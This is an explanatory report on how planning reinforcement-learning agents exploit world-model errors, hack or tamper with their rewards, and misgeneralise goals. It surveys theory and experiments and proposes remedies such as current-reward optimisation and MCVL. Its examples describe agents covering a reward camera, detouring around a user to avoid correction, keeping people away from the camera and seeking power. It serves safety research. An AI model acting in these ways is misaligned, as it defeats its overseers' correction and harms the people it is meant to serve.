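Raising either x or y alone increases both the real value and the predicted value, so the world model looks fairly good. But raising x by 0.01 and lowering y by 0.01 increases the real value by 0.01 and decreases the predicted value by 0.01. The new policy is then better than the old one in reality but worse in the model, so the two transition models are exploitable.

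The rates in each column form a *gradient*, an arrow pointing in the direction that raises that value fastest. Whenever the arrows for the real value and the predicted value point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises one value and lowers the other. Avoiding this requires both arrows to point the same way at every policy in the region. Because the values are ratios of polynomials in the dial settings, agreement throughout a small region forces agreement everywhere, and the two models would then put all policies in the same order.

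It follows that a world model is exploitable on any set of policies containing an open set, unless it orders all policies correctly or all policies have the same value under at least one of the two transition models. The argument requires only two value functions that disagree, for whatever reason, so it also yields Skalse and colleagues' theorem for rewards. It applies even if we consider only nearly deterministic policies or only near-optimal ones.

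The simulator will still rank some policies in the wrong order among those whose real return is within 0.1 of the best, but choosing the wrong one of these lowers the real return by at most 0.1.

We could also restrict the agent to a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues show that this helps for rewards, because apart from some degenerate cases there is always an unhackable proxy that differs meaningfully from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* finds no such guarantee for world models and gives a counterexample with three policies. Under any world model, one policy earns reward at every step, another never earns any, and the third falls in between. The guarantee fails because every model therefore ranks the three in the same order, which is not a case anyone needs to worry about.

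### Turning a wrong simulator into a wrong reward

Mathematically, model exploitation is a kind of reward hacking. If a faulty world model ranks two policies in the wrong order, we can construct a reward function that misranks them in the same way even when the world model is perfect.

In the nine-square room, a robot planning with the faulty model presses "up" at the start instead of going round the cupboard. To construct the new reward, we count how often each policy takes each action in each state of the real room, discounting later visits as usual, and subtract the good policy's counts from the bad policy's. This reward penalises every move along the real route and rewards pressing "up" on the starting square, so even a robot with a correct model of the room would press "up".

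A single bad choice may therefore not be enough to identify what went wrong. Someone who sees the robot pushing against the cupboard can't tell whether it has a faulty simulator or a perverse reward. But the construction fits only the two policies we started with, and it may not match the faulty model on any of the others.

The reverse construction, which recasts a reward error as a simulator error, can fail. A robot might have two buttons and be rewarded for every press of the green one, although its designers wanted it to press the blue one. The actual reward is higher for always pressing green, while the intended reward is higher for always pressing blue, so the rewards are hackable. But neither reward depends on where the robot ends up, so each policy has the same value under every transition model. No simulator error can therefore explain the robot's behaviour, and a better simulator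 would not improve it.

### How far ahead a planner can safely look

Since a designer may not care about tiny mistakes, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also introduces a tolerance, ε. Two transition models are ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders and the gap between those policies is more than ε in each model.

The *safe horizon* is the longest effective horizon at which this is guaranteed not to happen. It depends on the model's error, δ, which is the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, over all states and actions. If the reward for each step is between 0 and 1, the safe horizon is

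H(ε, δ) = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

For ε = 1, a tolerance equal to the most the agent can earn in one step, this simplifies to

H(1, δ) = 1 + 1/√δ.

The safe horizon is 11 steps with an error of δ = 0.01 and 101 steps with δ = 0.0001. A model that is a hundred times as accurate lets the planner plan safely only about nine times as far ahead.

The formula comes from a known limit on how much a policy's return can differ between two transition models. If h is the effective horizon, the difference is at most

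B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

If one policy's return is higher than another's by more than ε in the simulator but lower by more than ε in the real environment, the errors in their two returns must add up to more than 2ε. At least one error must then be larger than ε, which is impossible if B is no larger than ε. The safe horizon is the value of h at which B equals ε.

An example of the worst case is a robot that earns a reward of 1 per step for walking along a ledge with two lanes. One lane is safe, but in the other the robot has a 1 per cent chance at each step of falling off, after which it earns nothing. Its world model swaps the lanes, so the planner chooses the dangerous one. With an effective horizon of 11, the safe lane is worth 11 and the dangerous one 10, so the mistake loses the robot 1. With a horizon of 101, the lanes are worth 101 and 50.5, so the same mistake loses it half the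 reward it could have earned.

| Model error δ | Largest possible gap at horizon 11 | Largest possible gap at horizon 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 50.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.011 | 1 |

This result makes precise the familiar idea that model errors compound over time, but it is much less useful as a tool for engineers. The error δ is the largest in any situation, including those the agent will never encounter, and nobody can measure that for a robot that sees through a camera. In a maze where each move has only one possible outcome, leaving a single wall out of the simulator makes δ equal to 1. The safe horizon for ε = 1 is then only two steps.

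A large δ also needn't mean a large loss. The paper compares pairs of transition models in an environment with three states and an effective horizon of ten. In one pair, δ was 0.81 and the largest gap was 0.66. In another, δ was 0.64 but the largest gap was 4.35. The formula's upper bound on the gap was above 8 in both cases.

None of these theorems shows that an agent will find the policies its model misranks. A planner acts on the plan it ranks highest, so misranking two mediocre plans doesn't change what it does. Even a serious error at the top of the ranking matters only if the search reaches it. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative and leave open when a hackable proxy would be safe under limited optimisation.

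*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to what designers worry about. It starts from a base policy, such as the robot's current behaviour, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations that policy visits. In the formal version in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. A proxy no longer counts as hackable just because it ranks two mediocre policies in the wrong order. Planning isn't part of this definition either, though a planner might come closer to maximising the proxy than another agent would.

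### Predicted and actual rewards in trained agents

Researchers can test how much this matters in practice by comparing the rewards an agent predicts with the ones it gets. *When the World Model Lies* (Khassanov, 2026), an unreviewed preprint by an independent researcher, reports the most dramatic result. Khassanov trained DreamerV3 on AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot must find its way through a maze and almost never gets a reward until it learns how.

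After 500,000 steps, the agent's average reward was 1.50 in its imagined experience and 0.030 in its recorded real experience, so the imagined rewards were about 50 times too high. In real tests, the agent's return stayed below 0.05. These figures are averages over five training runs.

Khassanov presents the ratio as reaching 50 by the end of training, but his figures show it was already 50 after 100,000 steps, when the averages were 0.10 and 0.002. The absolute gap did grow, from about 0.1 to about 1.5. In a version of the maze with frequent rewards, the gap stayed below 0.05.

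The result shows that an agent can become far too optimistic inside its own simulator, but not that the simulator made the agent worse at the task. Khassanov compared the agent with THICK, which also has a world model, and a model-free agent might also have failed in a maze that gives so little reward. DreamerV3 acts directly from its learned policy, so any exploitation happened while it was training in imagination.

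*Dream-MPC* reports a case in which the planner did not appear to exploit errors in its simulator. The planner was added to a Dreamer agent and tested on Acrobot Swingup, a task in which the agent has to swing a two-jointed pendulum upright. Over three training runs with ten test episodes each, its predicted returns were close to the actual ones. The paper suggests that the differences were small because the planner looked only a short way ahead and planned again after every step. It also cautions that models of other environments may be less accurate.

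Another reason may be that the planner searched very little. It considered five candidate plans of 15 steps and adjusted each once, which took 75 evaluations of the world model per decision. An older planner in the same comparison used 120,000. A planner that makes small changes to its policy's actions has few chances to find a large error in the world model. Acrobot Swingup also gives frequent rewards, so the world model had many real rewards to learn from, as it did in the version of AntMaze where Khassanov found almost no gap.

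*Dream-MPC* reports that performance sometimes got worse when its planner looked further ahead or adjusted its plans more often. The paper suggests that an inaccurate model may be responsible, especially when the planner looked further ahead than the model had in training. That would be model exploitation, but the paper doesn't test this explanation separately.

They also studied Dog Run, in which an agent controls a simulated dog with 38 separate actions at each step. The planning agent TD-MPC2 overestimated future rewards early in training but underestimated them by the end, so planners are not always too optimistic. A related agent, BMPC, tended to earn lower returns in episodes where its value estimates were further off. This correlation was strongest when the policy acted without a planner (−0.74) and weaker with two different planners (−0.66 and −0.59). The researchers think that replanning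 may let an agent recover from some of its errors. The correlations give no sign that planning made the agent more sensitive to these errors, though they don't measure how much damage the errors did.

### What experience can correct

When the robot drives into the cupboard, its world model has predicted that it would move up one square, but its sensors show that it hasn't moved. The next training update can use the difference to correct the model, so that "up" no longer looks like the best move. The designers don't have to notice the mistake or explain it.

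The robot that spills its dirt gets no such evidence, because it predicted that cleaning the dirt up again would earn 10 points, and it did. It can't learn from driving around the room that its designers don't want this. Unless they change the reward or give it feedback, more experience will just make it better at spilling.

A planner's optimism can help correct its world model, because the planner goes where the model overrates the outcome and collects data there. Errors in the other direction last longer, because the planner avoids places that look worse than they are. In the Dog Run experiments, for example, a version of TD-MPC2 trained without its planner was used to estimate the value of a much better policy's behaviour. Its estimate was far too low and the same for nearly every episode, probably because it had never encountered such good situations. A version trained with a planner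 that tried many random action sequences made much smaller errors.

Correction can be slow, though, and it comes too late if the first mistake injures someone. Khassanov's agent kept collecting real experience throughout training, yet the gap between its imagined and real rewards kept growing. In a maze where the robot almost never reaches the goal, it gets few real examples of success to learn from. Other agents learn entirely from a fixed set of recordings and cannot check their predictions before deployment.

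For agents that learn from recordings, Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose correcting the world model by having people watch pairs of imagined episodes and pick the more realistic one. Their experiments replaced the people with a program that had access to the true environment and never made a mistake. Even so, the basic method needed about a million comparisons to match what a model could learn from 1,000 real moves. Focusing the comparisons on the parts of the maze where the model was most uncertain made the method far more practical. In ten-by-ten mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent.

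The comparisons help only if we ask people which of two imagined episodes is more realistic. They will probably then reject an episode in which the robot passes through a wall. If we instead ask which robot did the task better, they may well choose that episode because the robot got to the goal sooner, and their answer would teach the agent to value a shortcut that doesn't exist.

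## When an agent can foresee changes to its own reward

The cleaning robot's designers have mounted a camera on the ceiling, and the robot now earns 1 point for each step when the camera shows a clean floor. People keep walking in with muddy shoes, so even a diligent robot averages only 0.8 points per step. The robot could instead spend five steps climbing onto the cupboard and taping a picture of a clean floor over the lens. It would earn nothing during those five steps and 1 point per step afterwards.

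With a discount factor γ, cleaning is worth 0.8/(1 − γ) and covering the lens is worth γ⁵/(1 − γ). Covering the lens is worth more once γ⁵ exceeds 0.8, which requires a γ above about 0.956, or an effective horizon of more than about 23 steps. Two planners with the same world model and reward can therefore choose differently because one looks further ahead.

A planner can predict this payoff without having covered the lens. If it chooses actions by the reward it expects to receive, that prediction gives it a reason to tamper. The classic arguments about reward tampering concern agents that choose actions this way.

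### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011) generalised the argument in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. Their *delusion box* is any mechanism through which an agent can alter its own inputs before receiving them, and the picture over the lens is a crude example. At each step, the agent gives the box a short program, which the box applies to whatever the environment sends.

The agents are based on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a planner. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives each one a probability, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No real computer could run it, but it is useful for studying what an agent would do if it were not limited by skill.

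Ring and Orseau compare four agents that plan by the same procedure but maximise different things. Each has access to a box that can alter its inputs. The reinforcement-learning agent maximises its reward signal, so it programs the box to deliver full reward at every step. The goal-seeking agent uses its observations to judge whether it has reached its goal, so it fakes them when that is quicker than reaching the goal. The prediction-seeking agent scores a point for each input it predicts correctly, so it feeds itself an easily predicted sequence. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing about the world from inputs it wrote itself.

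The reinforcement-learning agent will try to use a box if it thinks one is likely enough to exist, even if it isn't certain. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward it expects if the box exists but goes unused, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Trying the box has an expected reward of at least p. Leaving it alone has an expected reward of at most pr + (1 − p), since the agent might earn the full 1 in a world without a box. The agent will therefore try the box whenever p exceeds 1/(2 − r). That threshold is 50 per cent for an agent that otherwise earns nothing, and 83 per cent for one that otherwise earns 0.8, like the diligent cleaning robot.

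Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough for p to be as high as necessary. Their argument therefore covers what an agent chooses once it has a way to tamper, but not whether a real agent would ever find one.

An agent that gives itself full reward is not necessarily harmless, because it may still act to protect that reward. In a second model, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's program. In one special case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" that always sets its own reward to 0, and the original agent can still observe the outside world while the box fakes its reward. The original agent then receives full reward for exactly as long as its program survives, so it behaves just like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

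The cleaning robot is in a similar position, because its picture raises its reward only until someone takes it down. A planner that foresees this has a reason to keep people away from the camera, which is much worse than failing to clean the floor.

### Two explanations for the same reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) addresses how an agent might come to believe that tampering would work. Cohen describes the paper's thought experiment in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that says how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and a program reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent has to learn its world model from experience, because nobody can write it a complete simulator of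 the real world as a programmer can for chess.

Two world models fit that experience equally well. In the box model, the reward is the number on the box, and in the camera model, it is whatever number reaches the camera. The designers want the agent to learn the box model, but ordinary data can't favour it because the two numbers have always been the same.

The agent could test the two models against each other by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the lens. This test will favour the camera model, since the reward does arrive through the camera. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent", and that no observation can refute the idea that the reward itself was what the designers wanted.

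A small probability can be enough to justify the test. Suppose the cleaning robot gives the camera model a probability of 5 per cent and can test it by holding a picture in front of the lens for one step. If the camera model is wrong, the robot earns 0 instead of 0.8 on that step. If it is right, the robot earns 1 instead of 0.8 on that step and every later one. With an effective horizon of h steps, the expected gain is 0.05 × 0.2 × h, and the expected loss is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The test is worthwhile if h is more than 76. At a probability of 1 per cent, the robot would need a horizon of about 400 steps.

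Cohen makes the same point in an online discussion. He argues that sufficiently advanced agents will probably have to test rival explanations of their reward, because they would otherwise fail at some tasks. If an agent with a long horizon would lose little by testing, it would then try tampering "just in case", even if it found the intended explanation quite a bit more plausible. He accepts that there are exceptions such as chess, where the intended explanation may be far simpler than any alternative.

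In an article for The Decoder, a technology news site, the researchers write that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, this is because such an agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave too little for growing food. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) had already argued in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to gain arbitrary power to intervene in its own reward.

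A robot with a picture over its camera would want more power even if it were 99.9 per cent sure of keeping the picture in place. Further precautions could gain it at most 0.001 points per step, but it no longer needs to clean, so it has no better use for its time. The disaster still depends on whether the robot could obtain enough power and defeat the people trying to stop it, and its ability to plan doesn't guarantee either.

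One reply is that the argument wrongly assumes an agent that pursues reward. Reinforcement learning uses reward to adjust an agent, so an agent rewarded for clean floors may learn to pursue clean floors without ever considering the reward signal. Steven Byrnes, for example, argues that planners can pursue learned values rather than reward, a view the next section covers. This reply is strongest for agents that never represent their reward, and weaker for a planner whose world model explicitly predicts future reward and whose search adds up those predictions.

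Designers can also make one of the argument's assumptions false. Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to do this and their concerns about each. The simplest is myopia, or giving the agent a short planning horizon. A cleaning robot with a horizon of ten steps would neither run the test nor cover the lens, but it would also be useless for any job that requires planning further ahead.

Neither reply requires weakening the planner's ability to predict the effects of tampering. A third approach uses that ability. The robot predicts in full detail what would happen if someone altered its reward, then judges that future by its current reward function.

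### Judging the future by today's reward

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) credit this idea to Schmidhuber, who needed it for a hypothetical program that could rewrite any part of itself, including its goals. They call it current-reward-function optimisation, which this report shortens to *current-reward optimisation*.

The running example is a gridworld in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there, but the agent starts with the wrong reward function, which gives +1 per step for each rock in the goal area and −1 for each diamond. A user standing near the start corrects the reward function if the agent walks past. The grid also has two switches, one for rocks and one for diamonds. Each flips the sign of the corresponding reward whenever the agent steps on it.

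Suppose the agent can push two rocks and one diamond into the goal area. Everitt and colleagues work out the best policy for three agents. The scores below follow from these numbers and apply once the agent has finished pushing.

| Agent | What it does | Reward received per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both rewards to +1 and brings everything | 3 | −1 |
| Current-reward, considers reward changes | Avoids the user and the switches, and brings the rocks | 2 | −2 |
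| Current-reward, ignores reward changes | Walks past the user and brings the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The standard agent maximises the reward it will receive, which is

R(S₁; Θ₁) + R(S₂; Θ₂) + R(S₃; Θ₃) + …

Here S₁, S₂ and so on are the predicted states, and Θ₁, Θ₂ and so on are the reward functions that apply at each step. Stepping on the diamond switch changes the later reward functions and therefore the total reward, so the agent has a reason to step on it.

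A current-reward agent making a decision at step 1 uses Θ₁ throughout:

R(S₁; Θ₁) + R(S₂; Θ₁) + R(S₃; Θ₁) + …

Flipping the diamond switch now gains the agent nothing, because the diamond will still be worth −1 under Θ₁. But the agent has to plan again at step 2, when it will use Θ₂. Its action at step 1 depends on whether its predictions take this into account.

The agent that considers reward changes predicts that meeting the user would make it bring the diamond and leave the rocks. That future is worth −1 per step under Θ₁. If the agent walks round the user, it will bring both rocks, which is worth 2. It walks round the user because it accurately foresees the correction.

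The agent that ignores reward changes makes its plans as if Θ₁ will govern all its later actions. It expects to bring the rocks whether or not it meets the user, so it has no reason to detour around the user. It walks past the user on its way to the rocks, receives the new reward function, and from then on plans to bring the diamond. If it has already pushed a rock into the goal area, it may have to push it out again.

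A planner with current-reward optimisation may therefore resist correction, but only in one of the two versions. In this example, the agent that protects its reward function does worse by the designers' standard than the one that tampers with it, because the protected function is wrong. If the original reward were right and the danger were an accidental change, the protective agent would be better.

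The agent that ignores reward changes is indifferent to correction and does not seek it out. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would keep pushing rocks because it would have no reason to go there. It also has no reason to avoid a switch in its path.

Everitt and colleagues describe another agent that does seek correction. It treats the user's feedback as evidence about what the user wants, and tries to maximise that. In the gridworld, it goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows the user is trustworthy. Its remaining incentive is to get more information, which is usually welcome but could lead it to interrogate the user forcefully. The designers must also specify in advance how feedback relates to what people want, and if they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

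The results for current-reward agents depend on the assumption that the reward function does not directly affect the world. If other agents could read it, for example, an agent might change its own reward function to convince them that it will cooperate. The results also assume that the agent does not care about its future reward functions for their own sake. For the agent that considers reward changes, they further assume that such changes reveal nothing about the world. Otherwise, the agent might alter its reward just to learn from the user's reaction.

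In their blog post *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter say that a clear design principle saves designers from guessing which agents are safe. This holds only as far as designers can check the assumptions behind it. The principle also does not prevent ordinary reward hacking, since a robot that spills dirt and cleans it up again is already following its current reward function.

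### When the reward function sees a false picture

Current-reward optimisation doesn't prevent the robot from covering the camera either. The robot still uses the original reward function, which gives 1 point whenever the image shows a clean floor. That function also gives 1 point to the image the robot predicts from a covered camera.

Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with the *input* to the reward function as a separate problem. In their second gridworld, the agent sees only four nearby squares, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's most recent view of the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to its view by visiting a certain square. It gets the highest reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal.

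In that example, the agent and its reward function share one camera, so the agent has some reason to leave the view alone because it needs accurate observations to find its way. The cleaning robot has no such reason to leave the ceiling camera alone, because it can steer by its own sensors while the reward function uses the camera's image.

To fix this, Everitt and colleagues follow Bill Hibbard in having the reward function score what the agent believes about the world instead of what a camera shows. A robot with an accurate world model can predict that the mud will still be there after it tapes a picture over the lens. If its reward depends on that prediction, it has no reason to cover the lens.

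The reward function must be able to read those beliefs, which in a modern agent are likely to be long lists of numbers inside a neural network. If it misreads some of them, the robot can earn reward by getting into a belief state that the function wrongly classifies as "clean". The world model must also keep track of the mud. Training it to predict future observations encourages this only if some of those observations could reveal the mud.

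Further training may change how an agent's world model represents its beliefs, so that the same reward function would favour different behaviour. An agent that takes such changes into account may try to prevent updates to its world model. An agent that ignores them has no incentive to interfere, as long as its reward function is fixed and its world model affects the outside world only through the agent's actions.

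Everitt and colleagues derive all of this from causal diagrams. Tampering can be useful to an agent only if some path in the diagram leads from its action, through the reward process, to the reward it is maximising. Such a path shows only that an incentive to tamper is possible. They report no experiments with trained agents and name practical algorithms as the next step.

### An agent that forecasts its own learning

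Five years later, *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turned the idea into a working algorithm, MCVL, which applies it to how an agent learns. Whenever an experience comes with a surprising reward, the agent predicts how learning from that experience would change it, and judges the result by its current values.

The experience here is a single *transition*: a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. MCVL has a value function and a model that predicts rewards, and it handles each new transition as follows.

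1. If the observed reward is close to the predicted one, the agent stores the transition and learns from it as usual.
2. Otherwise it makes two copies of itself. One copy trains for a while on the stored experience alone, and the other trains for equally long with the new transition added.
3. It simulates the behaviour of both copies from the same starting states. It scores them with its present reward model, and uses its present value function to estimate the reward beyond the end of the simulation.
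4. If the copy that learned from the new transition scores at least as well as the other, the agent stores the transition. If not, it discards the transition and restarts the episode.

Suppose the cleaning robot covers the lens by accident and receives an unexpected point. The copy that learns from this spends its time covering lenses. The robot's current reward model, trained on real cleaning, gives that copy a low score, so the robot discards the experience. If the robot had found a quicker route to the mud instead, the copy that learned it would have scored higher, and the robot would have kept the experience.

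Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, each with a source of reward that the designers did not intend.

| Task | How the agent can earn unintended reward |
|---|---|
| Box Moving | Push the box down to press a cell worth 5 points, when the aim is to move it up |
| Absent Supervisor | Take a forbidden short cut while no supervisor is there |
| Tomato Watering | Use a bucket that makes every tomato look watered |
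| Rocks and Diamonds | Step on a switch that changes the reward for rocks from −1 to +10 |
| Reacher, a robot arm | Hold the arm in a small region for 15 steps, for 50 points |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | Hit the ground hard at speed, so that a faulty sensor adds a bonus |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot | Run fast with its front tip near the ground, with a similar result |

They ran each task 10 times with different random seeds. The ordinary learners hacked the reward. In all seven tasks, MCVL did about as well on the intended objective as an "oracle" agent trained on the true reward. It reached good performance sooner than the oracle in three of the gridworlds.

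However, a simpler method did nearly as well, matching the oracle in five of the seven tasks. It froze the reward model after its initial training and let the agent learn from that model's predictions, without using forecasts. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from keeping the old reward model, which an agent can do without predicting its own future.

The forecasts made a clear difference in Absent Supervisor. Without them, nine of the ten agents with a frozen reward model did worse than the worst oracle agent. In one of the ten runs on Ant, the agent with the frozen model exploited errors in that model, and its predicted return rose far above anything it could really have achieved. (Tomato Watering was the other task in which freezing fell short, but there MCVL had a better world model to help it, so the comparison isn't fair.)

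When the agent does forecast, it has to look well ahead. In Box Moving, comparing the agent's behaviour just before and just after each training update did not reliably prevent hacking, because one update hardly changes what the agent does. By the time its behaviour changes noticeably, its values have shifted too, and it no longer scores the hack as worse. In the gridworlds, the agent simulated 5,000 updates by default.

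MCVL must also first learn from data that contain no hacking, or it cannot tell a hack from real progress. For the gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues collected these data in safe versions of the environments with the hack removed, which requires some idea of what the hack will be. For the robots, they used random movements, which were very unlikely to trigger the bonuses. In Box Moving, 300 training steps in the safe version were enough for every run to avoid hacking, but without any, MCVL did no better than the ordinary learner.

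The extra forecasts made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. Most of the experiments let the agent simulate its copies in the true environment, so the predictions were perfect. The only test with a learned world model was in Box Moving, where the method worked.

In Tomato Watering, for example, the bucket changes what the agent sees, so a world model that predicts only appearances would show a garden full of watered tomatoes, and the agent's values would rate that outcome highly. MCVL avoided the hack only when the researchers gave it a world model that tracked the real state of the tomatoes. Everitt and colleagues found the same requirement for rewards based on beliefs.

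Opryshko and colleagues prove that if MCVL's scores are always within ε of the intended return, it will reject any transition that would lower that return by more than 2ε. But ε depends on the reward model's worst error in any situation. With the usual gridworld settings, a worst error of 0.1 per step permits an undetected loss of about 3.1, when a perfect return is at most 20. The researchers expect the real gap to be smaller, because the same errors affect both copies and partly cancel.

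MCVL may also make an agent resist correction. In Opryshko and colleagues' version of Rocks and Diamonds, the agent starts with the right values, so it is good that it defends them, but in Everitt and colleagues' version it starts out valuing rocks. Under MCVL's rule, that agent would probably discard the experiences that follow the user's correction, because a copy that brings diamonds scores low by its current values. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated start can entrench bad preferences.

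### One simulator, three objectives

We can give the same cleaning robot three different objectives without changing its world model or its search. Suppose it can rewrite the code that computes its reward or cover the camera, and that either action would increase the total reward it receives within its planning horizon.

| What the planner adds up | Rewrites the code? | Covers the camera? |
|---|---|---|
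| The reward it expects to receive | Yes | Yes |
| Its current reward function, applied to predicted camera images | No | Yes |
| Its current reward function, applied to where it predicts the mud will be | No | No |

All three robots foresee the results of tampering equally well, so foresight can't explain why only some of them tamper. Ring and Orseau's four agents support the same conclusion, since they all plan in the same way but only the knowledge-seeking one has no lasting use for the box. For reward tampering, then, the claim about choice is false of planners in general, though it may well be true of those that maximise predicted reward.

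Many existing planners are like the robot in the top row, because their world models learn to predict whatever reward arrives. They may not tamper at first, because a reward predictor trained only on cleaning without tampering has no data on rewritten code and may predict no extra reward for it. But if the robot tampers once by accident and learns from the result, its reward predictor will start to predict more reward for tampering. The planner can then work out how to tamper again from anywhere in the room.

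Planning also makes the remedy easier to build. A planner can predict a future and score it separately, so its designers can choose which reward function does the scoring. The robot with the lookup table stores only one number per move, which combines what will happen with how much reward it will bring, so the robot can't judge an altered future by its old reward function. The learners in Opryshko and colleagues' experiments were also model-free, so they needed a reward model and a way to simulate what each copy would do before they could compare their two possible futures.

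## How a planner comes to pursue the wrong goal

A planner predicts futures with one component and scores them with another, so it can predict accurately and still pursue the wrong goal.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider an agent that has learned both its transition model and its reward model from experience. In an unfamiliar situation, such an agent may act incompetently (*capability misgeneralisation*) or competently pursue a goal that nobody intended (*goal misgeneralisation*). They argue that making the transition model more accurate should reduce capability misgeneralisation, but could increase goal misgeneralisation if the reward model is biased, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

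### Better predictions with the same wrong goal

The cleaning robot was trained in rooms where the large stain was always in the top-left corner, so its reward model learned to predict 10 points for reaching that corner. In a new, larger room, the stain is by the door, and the top-left corner is empty and ten moves away. Suppose the robot reaches the corner only if its world model predicts all ten moves correctly, the errors are independent, and the robot doesn't replan. If the model predicts each move correctly 90 per cent of the time, the robot reaches the corner with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. At 99 per cent per move, the probability rises to about 90 per cent.

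The stain stays on the floor whether the robot gets lost or competently pursues the wrong goal. The better world model has mostly replaced the first failure with the second. Only the second counts as goal misgeneralisation, so the rate of goal misgeneralisation rises partly by definition.

Whether anyone should mind depends on what happens in the corner. Let q be the chance that the robot has learned the wrong goal, b the benefit if it reaches the right one, h the harm if it reaches the wrong one, and s its chance of reaching whatever it aims for. The expected value of using the robot is then

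s × [(1 − q)b − qh].

Improving the world model from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies s, and therefore the expected value, by about 2.6, whether that value is positive or negative. With q = 0.1 and b = 1, the expected value rises from 0.14 to 0.36 if the harm is 5, but falls from −0.38 to −0.99 if the harm is 20.

This is a good argument for the claim about damage. It gives no reason to think q is higher for planners, and it would apply equally to a model-free robot that had learned to drive better. The figures also exaggerate the difference a world model makes, because a robot that replans after every move can recover from many of its wrong predictions.

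Ngo and colleagues use a planner mainly because its goal is easy to locate. Most of their paper assumes model-free training. They treat planning agents as out of scope, although they expect a similar analysis to apply.

### Why experience can leave the goal open

Ngo and colleagues give PlaNet, a 2018 agent that scores its rollouts with a learned reward model, as their example of a planner with an identifiable goal. If the reward model has learned a robust representation of some outcome, they count that outcome as PlaNet's goal. They add that nobody knows exactly what PlaNet's networks represent.

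A reward model learns from past rewards, and different goals can fit the same rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a program that books flights for a user named Alice. The program infers from two of her earlier choices how much she cares about cost, stops and night flights.

| Trip | Cost | Stops | Night flight? | Alice's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
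| First | 7 | 0 | Yes | Chosen |
| First | 4 | 1 | Yes | |
| First | 8 | 1 | No | |
| Second | 8 | 0 | Yes | Chosen |
| Second | 5 | 1 | Yes | |
| Second | 7 | 1 | No | |

Alice's real weights are −1 per unit of cost, −5 per stop and −3 for flying at night. She took the night flights because every alternative had a stop. But weights of +1, −5 and +2 predict the same two choices, and the program happens to infer these weights instead.

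Suppose the program must now choose between a direct daytime flight that costs 4 and a direct night flight that costs 9. The flights score −4 and −12 by Alice's weights but 4 and 11 by the program's, so it books the expensive night flight. The program has both flights' costs and departure times right, so a better world model wouldn't help.

More data on Alice's choices would help if some of it distinguished between the two sets of weights. If she had once chosen a cheaper direct day flight over a direct night flight, the program could have ruled out its mistaken weights.

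Ngo and colleagues expect agents to learn goals that consistently correlate with reward, and they give three reasons why some of those goals might be bad. People may repeatedly make the same mistake when giving rewards, such as rewarding an agent more for being convincing than for being right. An agent may learn to pursue the feedback itself, such as the number its supervisor records. A goal may also correlate with reward by coincidence, or because it is useful for many tasks, as acquiring resources is. None of these reasons depends on whether the agent plans.

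### When the value function sets the goal

Byrnes argues that when a planner uses a value function to score what lies beyond its rollouts, the learned values set its goal, so the planner is generally not trying to maximise reward. Reward shapes the goal during training. When an event brings more reward than the agent predicted, learning raises the value of whatever features the world model was representing at the time. For the cleaning robot, these could include the clean floor, the top-left corner, the sound of the brush or the arrival of the reward.

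The robot may therefore come to value several things, with the reward signal as only one of them. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) compares the robot to himself. He isn't trying to get heroin, however rewarding it might be.

If Byrnes is right, planners are less likely to seize control of their reward than the classic arguments suggest. But they may pursue a mixture of goals that nobody chose and that designers can't infer from the reward function.

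His account fits some planners better than others. In the nine-square room, a robot that simulates all four moves doesn't need a value function, so only its reward predictor matters. A robot that looks one move ahead relies almost entirely on its value function. Suppose the reward predictor has correctly learned that driving onto a stain earns points, but the value function has learned that squares near the top-left corner are good. If the stain is now elsewhere, the robot that looks one move ahead drives towards the corner, while the one that looks four moves ahead finds the stain.

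In this case, more planning prevents goal misgeneralisation. But if the error is in the reward predictor, which has learned to favour the corner, more planning makes goal misgeneralisation worse, because a robot that looks further ahead will reach the corner more reliably. The effect of planning therefore depends on which component contains the error, and an experiment that doesn't check this could show either effect.

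### The objection to LeCun's architecture

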